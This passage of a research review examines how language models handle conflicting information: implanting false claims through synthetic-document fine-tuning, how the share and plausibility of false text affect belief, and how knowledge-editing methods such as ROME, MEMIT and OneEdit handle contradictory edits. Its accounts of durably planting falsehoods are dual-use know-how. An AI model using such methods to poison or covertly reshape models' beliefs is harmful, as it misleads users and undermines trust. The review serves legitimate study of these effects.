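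These models seem to filter out only errors that are hard to predict. The falsehoods in forty thousand documents based on one description of an invented world are extremely predictable because they share a source. A real hoax that spreads from a single press release would have the same advantage over the accounts of honest reporters who make different mistakes.

The documents' apparent credibility had little effect on belief. When Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular, belief was about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but those revisions also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

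This counts against the idea that models already treat order as evidence about time and source, since a model that did so should respond differently to a claim from a respected institute than to one from an unknown source. However, the experiment favored the false claim because all the synthetic documents agreed with each other, so the new text never set a good source against a bad one. Whether models can learn from experience which sources to trust is a separate question.

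The forum post *Negation Neglect* describes how models may learn a statement even when their training data explicitly labels it as false. A commenter points out that people don't generally do this. Readers of the post did not come to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic medal, although it used that claim as an example.

### Does a plausible claim have an easier time?

Before fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most measures, this probability accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how well the 24 claims were implanted (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

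Some of the correlation must come from where the claims started, so it is weaker evidence that established beliefs resist change than it looks. Success was measured by how often the model agreed with a claim after fine-tuning, and plausible claims started with higher agreement. Before any fine-tuning, the original model already gave many answers that fitted the false claims about events after its cutoff. A claim whose agreement rises from 0.6 to 0.9 looks more successful than one that rises from 0.05 to 0.6, although the second has moved further.

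To measure resistance, one has to look at the change. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an independent study posted on a forum, did this with Llama models of three and eight billion weights. It used three of the same collection's egregious claims and measured belief with probes. Here is how the implanted claims themselves moved, along with the factor by which training multiplied the odds:

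| Claim | Documents | Model | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False advice on baking cakes | 40,000 | 3B | 0.27 | 0.80 | 11 |
| | | 8B | 0.09 | 0.47 | 9 |
| A new dwarf planet | 60,000 | 3B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 6 |
| | | 8B | 0.85 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 80,000 | 3B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4 |
| | | 8B | 0.40 | 0.94 | 24 |

In both models, the claim that started lowest also ended lowest, which fits the result from Slocum and colleagues. But the change in its odds was not unusually small. Three claims are too few to establish much, especially since they had different numbers of documents. The probe also probably doesn't measure belief very accurately, since it gave a starting probability of 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic depends on where you are.

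The study's main evidence comes from statements related to the implanted claims, such as the statement that schools had updated their science lessons after the discovery of a planet. Probabilities that started low rose the most, and those that started high fell the most. The rank correlation between initial probability and change was −0.67 for statements that the implanted claims should make more likely. The study concludes that extreme confidence does not make a belief stable.

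A Bayesian would instead expect belief to shift most for claims with intermediate probabilities, because the same evidence changes a probability less when it starts near 0 or 1. For example, evidence that favors a claim 4 to 1 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but only from 0.05 to 0.17.

Some of the negative correlation is a statistical artifact, however. A probability of 0.02 can hardly fall further, and if the first reading is too low by chance, the second will usually be higher. Unrelated control statements showed no systematic trend, so these effects are probably not the full explanation. But training on falsehoods also made the probe worse at separating true statements from false ones in general. In the larger model, the gap between its average readings for obviously true and obviously false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue did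 not change the gap, while training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75. An extreme reading could therefore move toward the middle because the probe works less well, even if that particular belief has not changed.

It seems fairly safe to say that training a model to assert and defend a claim is easier when the claim is plausible. It is much less clear that strong prior confidence makes a model's beliefs more resistant to change, rather than just meaning that they have to change by a larger amount.

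### Surprising claims and lasting memories

An earlier finding seems to contradict even the first of these conclusions. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted odd paragraphs into the training data while fine-tuning Google's PaLM-8B on unrelated instructions. Five of the paragraphs conflicted with common knowledge. For each, the researchers also made a mundane version that used the same keywords sensibly, and a version with the words in random order.

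The model could still predict some keywords of the conflicting paragraphs 10,000 steps after it last trained on them, in some cases having seen them as few as ten times. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions sooner. Sun, Miller and colleagues also found that a conflicting paragraph and the instruction training changed the weights in almost entirely different directions, which may be why later training left the memory intact.

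The experiment showed that a claim can survive a lot of unrelated training. It tested only whether the model could fill in the right words, not whether it would reason from the claim or defend it. The later text also never contradicted the odd paragraphs, and a correction would be a harder test of persistence.

The follow-up, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), used 1,320 texts instead of five facts and tested how far a new text spills over into unrelated answers. After training on a passage that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model might also describe sand, skin or polluted water as vermilion. The researchers could predict the amount of spillover from the probability the model gave the keyword (here, "vermilion") before training. Spillover was noticeable when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there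 was very little above that threshold. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The researchers also found two ways to reduce spillover by 50 to 95 percent. One was to rewrite the text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually.

Together with Slocum and colleagues' work, these results suggest that surprise affects what a model remembers differently from what it believes. An unlikely word produces a large gradient, so it probably leaves a larger trace in the weights. That trace can last a long time and affect outputs where it doesn't belong, without making the model treat the claim as true. A model may remember an egregious claim and still reject it when asked to criticize it.

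### Varying the share of false text

In all the experiments described so far, nearly all the new text about a claim supported the falsehood. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of text that did. They paired each of 52 stable facts with a wrong alternative, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text that stated either the right or the wrong answer in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts.

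| Share of the new text that was false | Answers giving the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and up to about 64% |

The share of answers that matched neither alternative generally stayed between 25 and 35 percent, so the models mostly switched from right answers to wrong ones instead of becoming uncertain.

A claim does not prevail just because it appears later in training. Even at 10 percent, the false text came after all of pretraining, but the true claim still prevailed because more of the new text was true.

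In the middle row, the new text was evenly split and gave no reason to prefer either answer, so earlier knowledge should have decided it. Someone who had spent years reading that cheetahs are the fastest animals would stay almost certain of it. These models gave the false answer about 30 percent of the time and the correct one perhaps 32 to 48 percent of the time. Pretraining still seems to have had some influence, but much less than it should have. This is probably the best available evidence that recent text gets extra weight, though the new text could also have had this effect because it was far more concentrated on these 52 facts than anything in pretraining.

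Beliefs about common, concrete facts shifted more than beliefs about specialized facts or facts tied to a particular time. If more support in pretraining made beliefs harder to change, beliefs about common facts should have shifted least, since they presumably had the most support.

Churina and colleagues also found that beliefs tended to flip abruptly after long periods of stability. With entirely false text, beliefs shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. They interpret this as a threshold beyond which the false association quickly becomes dominant. Part of the abruptness may come from the measure, which counts a belief as flipped when the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. In the toy rule from the introduction, p changes smoothly, but the more probable chair still switches all at once.

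A more serious problem with calling the final models convinced is that, by the time many of their beliefs had flipped, training may have damaged them as much as it persuaded them. Up to about 300 steps, models could coherently justify wrong answers. After more than 1,000, they still gave the wrong answers, but their justifications broke down into loops and fragments. Their commonsense reasoning also got much worse, while that of a comparison model that continued training without the false text declined only modestly.

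### When both answers remain

Sometimes neither earlier knowledge nor later training fully prevails. In an appendix to *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 real facts, replaced the answers with wrong ones (such as Paris for the capital of Germany), and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the result. They asked the model about each fact in ten ways.

The original model had known 30 percent of the facts. After training, it gave these answers about them:

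| Answer | Share of previously known facts |
|---|---|
| Only the new, wrong answer | 29.1% |
| Both answers | 37.2% |
| Only the original, correct answer | 12.2% |
| Neither | 21.4% |

The model therefore most often gave both answers. In total, the new answer appeared for about 66 percent of known facts, and the old one survived for about 49 percent. The new answer appeared for only 55.6 percent of facts the model hadn't known. Knowing the right answer beforehand didn't visibly protect the model against learning the wrong one. This may be because a model learns new things more easily about a country or person it already knows.

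The training procedure was unusual, however. The model first memorized pairs joined by a meaningless symbol, roughly "Germany [X] Paris", and only later learned from other sentences that the symbol stood for "has as its capital". The pairs therefore didn't openly contradict the model's knowledge until the second stage gave the symbol a meaning. Ordinary text would contradict that knowledge from the start, so the balance between old and new answers might be different.

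### The experiment that would separate the causes

None of these designs can isolate the effect of coming last:

| Study | Which claim came last | What else differed between the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Always the false one | Plausibility, style, and an unknown amount of earlier text |
| Churina and colleagues | Both, in varying shares, after pretraining on the truth | Plausibility and an unknown amount of earlier text |
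| Wu and colleagues | Always the false one | Plausibility, training method, and an unknown amount of earlier text |
| Pham and colleagues | Neither, since the two were mixed together | Very little |

Clemente and colleagues always put the contradictions in the final stage, so their study has the same limitation as the first of these. Fabre and colleagues, and Zhao and Zhu, did vary the order, but they compared date order with random order rather than swapping two contradictory accounts of the same thing.

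Pham and colleagues come closest to the right materials. Because the people in their paired biographies were invented, the models had no earlier opinion about them. After training on the mixture, the models gave the two versions almost exactly equal probability:

| Model | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 |
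| Qwen3 4B | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Models trained on only one version gave that version a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. Across different wordings of the question, models trained on both versions produced both answers in 48 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL and over 65 percent for the others. This is a good result when the two versions are equal in amount and plausibility and appear in random order. A swap experiment could use it as the baseline.

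Suppose an experimenter invents a thousand companies and writes equal numbers of articles naming Lind and Okafor, or a similar pair, as chair of each. One copy of a model trains on the Lind articles and then the Okafor articles, and another copy does the reverse. Let a be the final log odds on Lind in the first copy and b the final log odds on Lind in the second. If the advantage of coming last simply adds to everything else that favors one name, then

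advantage of coming last = (b − a)/2

everything else = (a + b)/2

An experiment with only one order measures a and has to guess at b. Suppose the first copy ends up giving Lind a probability of 0.2:

| Lind's probability when Lind comes first | When Lind comes last | Advantage of coming last | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 in favor of Okafor |
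| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.39 in favor of Okafor |

Order explains all of the result in the top row and none of it in the bottom row. The studies of implanted claims all cover only the condition in the first column, so they can't show whether order explains their results.

The experiment should use the same learning rate in both stages, because a higher rate would give one stage an unfair advantage. It should also fix the number of training steps in advance, since training until the new answer prevails, as Zhao and Zhu did with their corrections, guarantees the result. Adding a third stage of unrelated text would show whether any advantage for the later articles lasts after the model trains on other material. The result could still differ for beliefs that took trillions of tokens to form, so a good experiment would also vary the amount of text in the first stage.

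The four views differ on what a well-behaved model should do here. If order should make no difference, and the articles are undated and equally reliable, both copies should end near even odds. If the latest information should win, the copies should name opposite people. The toy rule, starting from 0.5 with η = 0.1 and ten articles on each side, gives Lind 0.29 in one order and 0.71 in the other. If models instead protected whatever they learned first, the advantage of coming last would be negative.

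Testing the view that order is only evidence would take one more version, in which every article has a date and the dates don't always match the training order. Both copies should then name the company chair given in the later-dated articles, even when they trained on those articles first. If the articles disagreed about a founder's birthplace, the dates alone should make no difference.

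## Knowledge edits that contradict earlier edits or leave consequences unchanged

Giving a model conflicting claims takes much less work with knowledge edits than with thousands of synthetic documents. A developer can change one of the model's answers in seconds, change it again, and see which version the model gives. Each edit is explicitly meant to override the earlier answer, so editing is an easy test for the view that the latest information should prevail. Under that view, the model only has to adopt the new claim, drop whatever contradicts it, and otherwise change as little as possible.

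Edited models usually adopt the new claim. They are much worse at dropping a differently worded older claim that contradicts it, and at changing other answers that depended on the old claim.

### How an edit changes one association

Locate-and-edit methods treat part of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject such as "Marie", a weight matrix W in a given layer turns a vector k, the key, into another vector Wk, the stored value, which later layers use to complete the sentence. To change the model's answer for Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, one such method, ROME, finds a layer that seems to matter for this fact. It then computes a value m that would make "Jacques" the likely completion, and changes W so that Wk equals m.

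MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, give its formula, which for one fact and one layer adds this to W:

Δ = r kᵀ(C + k kᵀ)⁻¹, where r = m − Wk

The matrix C summarizes the keys of the model's existing knowledge and is used to limit changes to that knowledge. Let a = kᵀC⁻¹k, which is larger when k is unlike the existing keys. Some algebra shows that the edit closes a fraction a/(1 + a) of the gap between the old value and m. With a = 9, it closes nine-tenths. This is the toy rule from the introduction with η = a/(1 + a), applied to a vector instead of a probability. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the same edits, the size of the remaining gap kept shrinking and fell below 0.01 after 12 repetitions.

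The edit also changes the value for any other key k′ by r × kᵀC⁻¹k′/(1 + a), which is close to zero unless k′ resembles k. The answer to a reworded question about Marie's husband should therefore change too, because the question produces a similar key, but the answer to a question about Jacques's wife may stay the same, because its key is different.

In a small fine-tuning edit, the developer skips the lookup step and takes a few dozen gradient steps that raise the probability of "Jacques" after "Marie's husband is", often changing only one layer. Another method, MEND, uses a separately trained network to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a more precise change. None of these methods includes a check of what else the model believes about Marie or Jacques.

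### Three kinds of conflict between edits

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, built a dataset called ConflictEdit to test what happens when two edits in a row disagree. It contains thousands of pairs of edits based on facts from Wikidata, which conflict in one of two ways, called reverse and composite. As a reference, Li and colleagues also tested coverage edits, in which the second edit simply changes the same answer again. Here is an example of each:

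| Conflict | First edit | Second edit | Claim that should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The chair is Okafor, not Lind | The chair is Moreau, not Okafor | The chair is Okafor |
| Reverse | Marie's husband is Jacques, not Pierre | Jacques's wife is Maurice, not Marie | Marie's husband is Jacques |
| Composite | *Hamlet* was written in French, not English | Shakespeare wrote in German, not French | *Hamlet* was written in French |

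The main measure, the conflict score, is the share of pairs for which the new fact is more probable than the old one after both edits. A model can do well on it while still giving the old fact plenty of probability, so Li and colleagues also measured how far that probability fell:

conflict magnitude = (p₁ − p₂)/p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of the old fact after the first edit, and p₂ is its probability after the second. If the probability of "the chair is Okafor" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the magnitude is 0.75.

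These results are for GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. For the reverse conflict, the score compares "Maurice's husband is Jacques" with "Marie's husband is Jacques".

| Method | Coverage: conflict score | Coverage: fall in old fact | Reverse: conflict score | Reverse: fall in old fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 99.9% | 4% | 97% |
| MEND | 96% | 82% | 6% | 61% |
| ROME | 99.8% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
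| MEMIT | 99.6% | 89% | 0% | −1% |

In coverage conflicts, the later edit nearly always prevails. Both edits have the same subject and relation, so a locate-and-edit method uses nearly the same key for both, and the second overwrites the first, though not always completely. In the smaller GPT-2 XL, MEMIT made the new fact more probable than the old one in 84 percent of cases but reduced the old fact's probability by only 32 percent.

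In reverse conflicts, ROME and MEMIT left the old fact untouched. (Li and colleagues' discussion names MEND instead of ROME here, but their numbers indicate ROME.) We would expect this from the formula, because one edit is attached to the key for Marie and the other to the key for Jacques, so the new edit doesn't reach the old one. The model then gives Jacques a different spouse depending on whom the question mentions first. Li and colleagues connect the failure to the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A".

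Fine-tuning seems to do better, since it nearly eliminated the claim that Marie's husband is Jacques. Li and colleagues suggest that gradient methods are better at detecting the reversed fact. But the fine-tuned model hardly ever preferred the correct replacement, so it may have lost the old answer only as a side effect. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) later reported that a fine-tuning edit to GPT-J left fewer than 1 percent of unrelated answers unchanged. That experiment used a different fine-tuning setup, but a method that changes nearly every answer will also change the ones it is supposed to remove.

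### Two edits that collide through a rule

The *Hamlet* edits don't share a subject or a relation. They conflict only because the model also knows that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's, which Li and colleagues call the tied fact. They checked that each model knew the tied fact before editing, and expected it to conclude after both edits that *Hamlet* was written in German. For GPT-J, conflicts of this kind came out as follows:

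| Method | German more probable than French for *Hamlet* | Fall in probability of French | Fall in probability of the tied fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| MEND | 74% | 64% | 43% |
| ROME | 29% | 39% | 81% |
| MEMIT | 49% | 29% | 65% |

Fine-tuning produces the expected answer most often, but it also does the most damage to the model's recall of the fact that justifies that answer. A model that no longer connects Shakespeare with *Hamlet* is probably not inferring the play's language from the playwright's. More likely, training on "German" made that word more probable for many related prompts. The conflict score can't distinguish this effect from reasoning.

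Whether German is the right answer is also debatable. Li and colleagues use a rule that infers an author's language from the language of a notable work. Inferring the work's language from the author's requires assuming that an author writes in only one language, and some write in two. Restrained revision would give German, but lexicographic revision would give up the claim that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* instead. ROME's average results look a bit like lexicographic revision, since *Hamlet* is usually still in French and the tied fact, Shakespeare's authorship, is much weaker. That is probably a coincidence, because ROME doesn't compare the three claims.

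These methods don't seem to implement any consistent policy for conflicts that depend on a third belief. The outcome depends on which weights the method happens to change.

### Removing the earlier edit first

One proposed remedy is rollback, which undoes the old edit before making the new one. Zhang and colleagues' system, OneEdit, saves the change that each edit makes to the weights, and keeps a separate database of facts. When a new edit has the same subject and relation as a stored fact but a different answer, the system takes these steps:

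1. It subtracts the saved weight change for the old edit.
2. It deletes the old fact from the database and adds the new one.
3. It edits the model to give the new answer, and saves that change as well.

For reversible relations such as marriage, the system also stores and edits the reversed fact, so the Maurice edit explicitly conflicts with a stored fact about Jacques's wife.

Subtracting the saved weight change is a better way to undo an edit than editing the old answer back in, because it restores the original weights exactly if nothing else has changed them since. Li and colleagues tested editing back on questions with several correct answers, such as where someone studied. They changed one correct answer to a wrong one and then changed it back. After both edits with ROME, GPT-J gave a lower probability than before to between 67 and 79 percent of the other correct answers, which neither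 edit had mentioned. Giving MEMIT three correct answers as the target instead of one reduced the figure to between 2 and 4 percent, although the edits then succeeded somewhat less often.

Zhang and colleagues tested OneEdit by changing the same fact three times. Here is how MEMIT did with and without it:

| Model | Method | Gives the new answer | Unrelated answers unchanged | Correct when reversed | Correct one step away |
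|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT alone | 99% | 33% | 54% | 38% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with OneEdit | 83% | 98% | 86% | 70% |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT alone | 99.9% | 99.8% | 54% | 38% |
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT with OneEdit | 85% | 99% | 86% | 72% |

Rollback probably explains why GPT-J kept its unrelated answers. It can't explain the results in the last two columns. Those improve because the system uses its database to derive reversed and related facts and writes them into the model as extra edits, so the model memorizes these facts instead of inferring them. GPT-J also gives the new answer less often with OneEdit than without it. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as a prototype and say that mistakes in converting sentences into database entries limit it.

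Rollback can only remove an edit that a developer made separately and saved. If the model learned Lind's name in pretraining, there is no saved edit to subtract. Removing an edit may also disrupt later ones, because the editing method calculated them for a model that still contained it.

Even when rollback works perfectly, it is a crude way to implement the view that the latest claim should win. After Okafor replaces Lind, the database holds one chair and no dates, so if Okafor succeeded Lind, the system has deleted the true fact that Lind was once chair. But the ability to reverse an edit is valuable when the latest claim turns out to be malicious.

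Some conflicting edits have no order. Zheng and colleagues study a setup in which several organizations privately edit copies of one model and a server then merges the copies. If two organizations give different answers to the same question in the same round, neither edit is the latest. In 1,000 such conflicts, the merged model gave the researchers' chosen answer only 37 percent of the time. Choosing one edit by a fixed rule, such as first come, first served, and reinforcing it with related facts raised this to 77.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this setup shows which answer should be kept, so the rule makes the model consistent without making it more likely to be right.

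### Comparing an edited model with a Bayesian

ConflictEdit shows whether a model favors one claim over another, but not how probable each claim should be. Nobody knows those probabilities exactly for real facts, so Hase and colleagues invented a world in which they could calculate them.

The corpus consisted of simple sentences about people, places and other entities from Wikidata, such as one saying that Arthur Green attended a certain school of architecture. It had 204 million tokens and covered 100,000 facts. Each fact had ten sentences, and the corpus was deliberately noisy, with at least six of the ten giving the true answer. Some facts also depended on others, through five pairs of relations. For example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation, and where they were born affected their probable citizenship.

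Hase and colleagues then trained a language model with 83 million weights on this corpus from scratch, for five passes. It learned more than 90 percent of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For a basic fact such as a school, the Bayesian starts with one imaginary observation of each possible answer and adds the real ones:

P(school) = (1 + sentences naming that school) / (the same sum over all schools)

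For a dependent fact, it averages over the possible schools:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose only two schools are possible, and six sentences say that Arthur Green studied architecture while four say music. The Bayesian gives architecture a probability of 7/12, or about 0.58. If 80 percent of people from the architecture school and 10 percent of people from the music school are architects, the probability that Green is an architect is about 0.51.

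Most editing tests treat an edit as certain. Hase and colleagues treated it as evidence with a stated weight, equivalent to giving the Bayesian model a number of additional sentences. For their reported results, they used the smallest weight that made the new answer at least 95 percent probable. In the example, changing Green's school to music would take the equivalent of 128 new sentences, and the probability that Green is an architect should then fall from 0.51 to about 0.14.

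The researchers edited the language model by fine-tuning, using 40 gradient steps and a very restricted change to each weight matrix, which makes the method similar to ROME. They wrote 5,000 test cases. The most informative are those in which the edit should change the most probable answer to a dependent question:

| Question | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact (Green's school) | 90% | 100% |
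| The dependent fact (Green's occupation) | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for someone else | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for someone else | 98% | 98% |

The correct answers about occupations changed and the model apparently kept giving the old ones, so the fall from 97 to 1 percent doesn't mean that editing scrambled its answers. In one example, an edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, whose graduates in this world are mostly politicians. The model accepted the new university but didn't infer that her occupation had changed from Hollywood producer to politician.

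The model accepted every edit, satisfying the success postulate, but failed to keep its beliefs coherent. Measured against the Bayesian standard, the average error in its probability for the edited fact fell from 0.20 to 0.04, while the average error for dependent facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Facts about other people were unaffected.

A test that checks only for the new answer and for damage to unrelated facts would give this edit nearly full marks. It would also reward the model for changing as little as possible, even though some of the unchanged beliefs had just lost their support. Leaving consequences unchanged is fine when they already fit the correction. When Hase and colleagues edited facts that the model had failed to learn in pretraining, 97 percent of its dependent answers were still correct afterward.

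Even after the edited model learned to complete "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university, it did not predict that the completed sentence "is true". It was bad at this before the edit too. Across all the edits, the average gap between the probability it gave an answer and the probability it gave the statement that the answer was true rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

### How much the Bayesian test shows

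The Bayesian standard is stricter than it may look. The corpus contained ten sentences directly about each person's occupation. In ordinary life, someone who has read several reports that Coates is a producer wouldn't stop believing it after learning that Coates went to a different university. The Bayesian does stop believing it, because Hase and colleagues built their world so that a person's occupation depends only on the school, and told the Bayesian so. The language model had to learn this from other people's biographies. Nobody in its training data changed schools, so it had no example of one belief changing because another had. A score of 1 percent therefore shows that the edit didn't trigger the right inference in this world, but not that the model's answer was unreasonable given its training data.

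The model is also tiny. Hase and colleagues say it could memorize the corpus but lacked basic logical skills that larger models have, and they leave open whether edits to a larger model would work better. They also tested only one editing method.

Experiments on larger models suggest that the failure becomes less extreme but doesn't go away. When Zhang and colleagues made single edits to Qwen2-7B with MEMIT, it correctly answered about 40 percent of questions one step away from the edited fact. These answers followed from the edit with certainty, so they should have been easier than the probabilistic ones. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using the newer editing method AlphaEdit. The models still answered reversed questions with the old knowledge after they had begun to answer direct questions with the new fact. This fits AlphaEdit's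 poor results in Slocum and colleagues' tests of how deeply models believe implanted claims.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that edits spread too far and alter related facts they shouldn't. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they measure overspreading partly by the share of related questions the model gets wrong, and that share also rises when an edit fails to change a consequence it should have changed. The two problems need opposite fixes, so a useful test has to distinguish them.

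### Long sequences of edits

Successive edits do not always conflict. If a developer corrects a company's chair and later corrects the birthplace of an unrelated singer, both corrections should stand. Losing the first would be forgetting, which none of the four views supports. When the later edit contradicts the earlier one, the developer may want the earlier one to be lost.

Models may forget little over a handful of unrelated edits. Luo and colleagues edited five facts in turn and retested the earlier ones each time. Accuracy on questions about the first fact was 55.0 percent after its own edit and 53.5 percent after all five. The other facts were similarly stable. But the questions were multiple choice with four options, so 55 percent accuracy doesn't indicate a very strong belief. Stability also depended on the method. With an unlearning technique that the researchers had adapted to teach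 replacement facts, accuracy on the first fact fell from 54.2 to 27.2 percent, close to guessing.

Many methods fail badly over thousands of edits. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, then retested the earliest ones. They used two standard fact datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. The CounterFact column below uses a strict measure, based on whether each token of the new answer is the model's top choice.

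| Method | Accuracy on the earliest edits, ZsRE | Accuracy on the earliest edits, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 38% | 1% |
| ROME | 3% | 1% |
| AlphaEdit | 9% | 2% |
| RLEdit | 71% | 21% |
| HiEdit | 75% | 23% |

The unedited model already knew 38 percent of the ZsRE answers, but after 8,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, its accuracy across all of them was only about 15 percent. The later edits had destroyed earlier knowledge as well as earlier edits, without contradicting either. Most of the recent edits had failed too, so newer information was not simply replacing older information.

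RLEdit and HiEdit both train a helper network to produce the weight changes, and reward it for how well a whole sequence of edits turns out, not just the latest one. HiEdit also learns which layers to change for each fact, and changes only half of the available ones. Wang and colleagues argue that older methods cause needless damage by changing the same layers for every fact. HiEdit's better results support this, though RLEdit, which doesn't choose layers, had already achieved most of the improvement over AlphaEdit.

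A recency effect remains even with these methods. Averaged over the original and reworded ZsRE questions, HiEdit's score was about 81 percent on all 8,000 edits and 75 percent on the earliest, while RLEdit's was about 80 and 71 percent. The earliest facts weren't harder, since the unedited model did slightly better on them than on the full set. The gap is a fairly clean sign that position in the sequence matters, because no edit gave evidence against another.

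### Protecting old edits may obstruct corrections

Zheng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of forgetting. In MEMIT's formula, the matrix C protects the knowledge stored in the model before editing began. C normally stays fixed, so it doesn't protect facts added later. They propose adding the keys of each batch of edits to C. After 1,000 further rounds of editing GPT-J, success on the original CounterFact edits fell from 99 to 85 percent with a fixed C, but only to 97 percent with an updated one. On ZsRE, it fell from 92 to 66 percent with a fixed C and to 84 percent with an updated one.

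They made sure that none of the later edits conflicted with the original ones. If there had been conflicts, the same protection might have got in the way. To see why, take the simplest case again, with one layer, one key and a = 9, and suppose that two edits give different values for that key. The formula determines how much each value contributes to the final result:

| Treatment of C | Original value | First edit | Second edit |
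|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Updated with the first edit's key | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With a fixed C, the latest edit dominates, whereas with an updated C the two edits count equally and their order makes no difference, as in Bayesian updating on two equally strong pieces of evidence. Equal weighting is good if the edits are independent reports of unknown quality, but bad if the second is a considered correction of the first, because the internal vector then moves only about halfway to the corrected value. These shares of the vector are not probabilities, and a real method edits several layers and can repeat an edit that falls short. Zheng and colleagues also let the developer choose how heavily to weight the new keys, so the conflict could be milder or more severe in practice.

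If a developer knows that an edit corrects an earlier one, they can avoid the problem by rolling back the earlier edit and removing its key from C before making the new edit. This requires keeping a record of past edits and deciding whether the new edit replaces any of them.

A method that preserves everything would do well in a test of successive edits and badly in a test of conflicting ones, and a method that readily overwrites old answers could do the reverse. A more informative test would mix both kinds of edit in one long sequence, state some contradictions in reversed or indirect form, and score the model on both what it should keep and what it should drop. Wang and colleagues' 8,000 edits test only what a model should keep, and ConflictEdit tests only pairs of edits.

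## Whether the earlier belief is erased or only suppressed

Suppose a model trains on articles naming Lind as chair, then on articles naming Okafor, and now answers "Okafor" when asked who the chair is. The later training may have erased what the model learned about Lind. Or the weights may still contain both names, and most questions now lead the model to answer "Okafor".

If both versions survive, the model hasn't really revised its belief, because its answer depends on the prompt. A developer who wants a different answer may only need to make the model favor one it has already learned. And if a correction only suppressed a hoax, an unusual prompt or further training could bring the hoax back.

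It isn't always a fault when an earlier belief survives later training, since a model needs old answers for questions about the past. Even if the early articles about Lind were wrong, it could be useful for the model to retain a record that newspapers once named Lind. But retaining a retracted claim is risky, as the continued influence effect shows in people, who often keep relying on a claim after it has been retracted.

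A reasonable test is whether the old answer returns after a change that doesn't itself supply it, and appears more often than in a model that never learned it. If so, later training only suppressed the earlier belief. Failing to find such a change is weaker evidence that the belief was erased, since another prompt might have brought the answer back.

### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights. In the main experiment, the smaller model learned twenty facts one at a time, with each round of training starting from the weights left by the previous one. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts conflicted with general knowledge, but they did not contradict one another, so learning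 a later fact did not require the model to drop an earlier one.

The researchers compared two kinds of training data. The repeated statements were the same sentence in two formats. The varied examples were 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. The researchers then asked the model new questions, some of which required using the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

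Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only restated the fact. Immediately after training on repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Repetition had mostly taught the models to recite facts they often couldn't use, so their belief in those facts was weak even before any forgetting.

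After training on the twentieth fact, the four-billion-parameter model answered only 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen correctly (under strict grading) if it had trained on repeated statements, and 46 percent if it had trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, it scored 2.9 percent with repeated statements and 36.8 percent with varied examples.

To find out whether the training of the earlier fact or of the later ones was responsible, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the two separately. They repeated this for 24 different first facts. Here is how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly:

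| Training for the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

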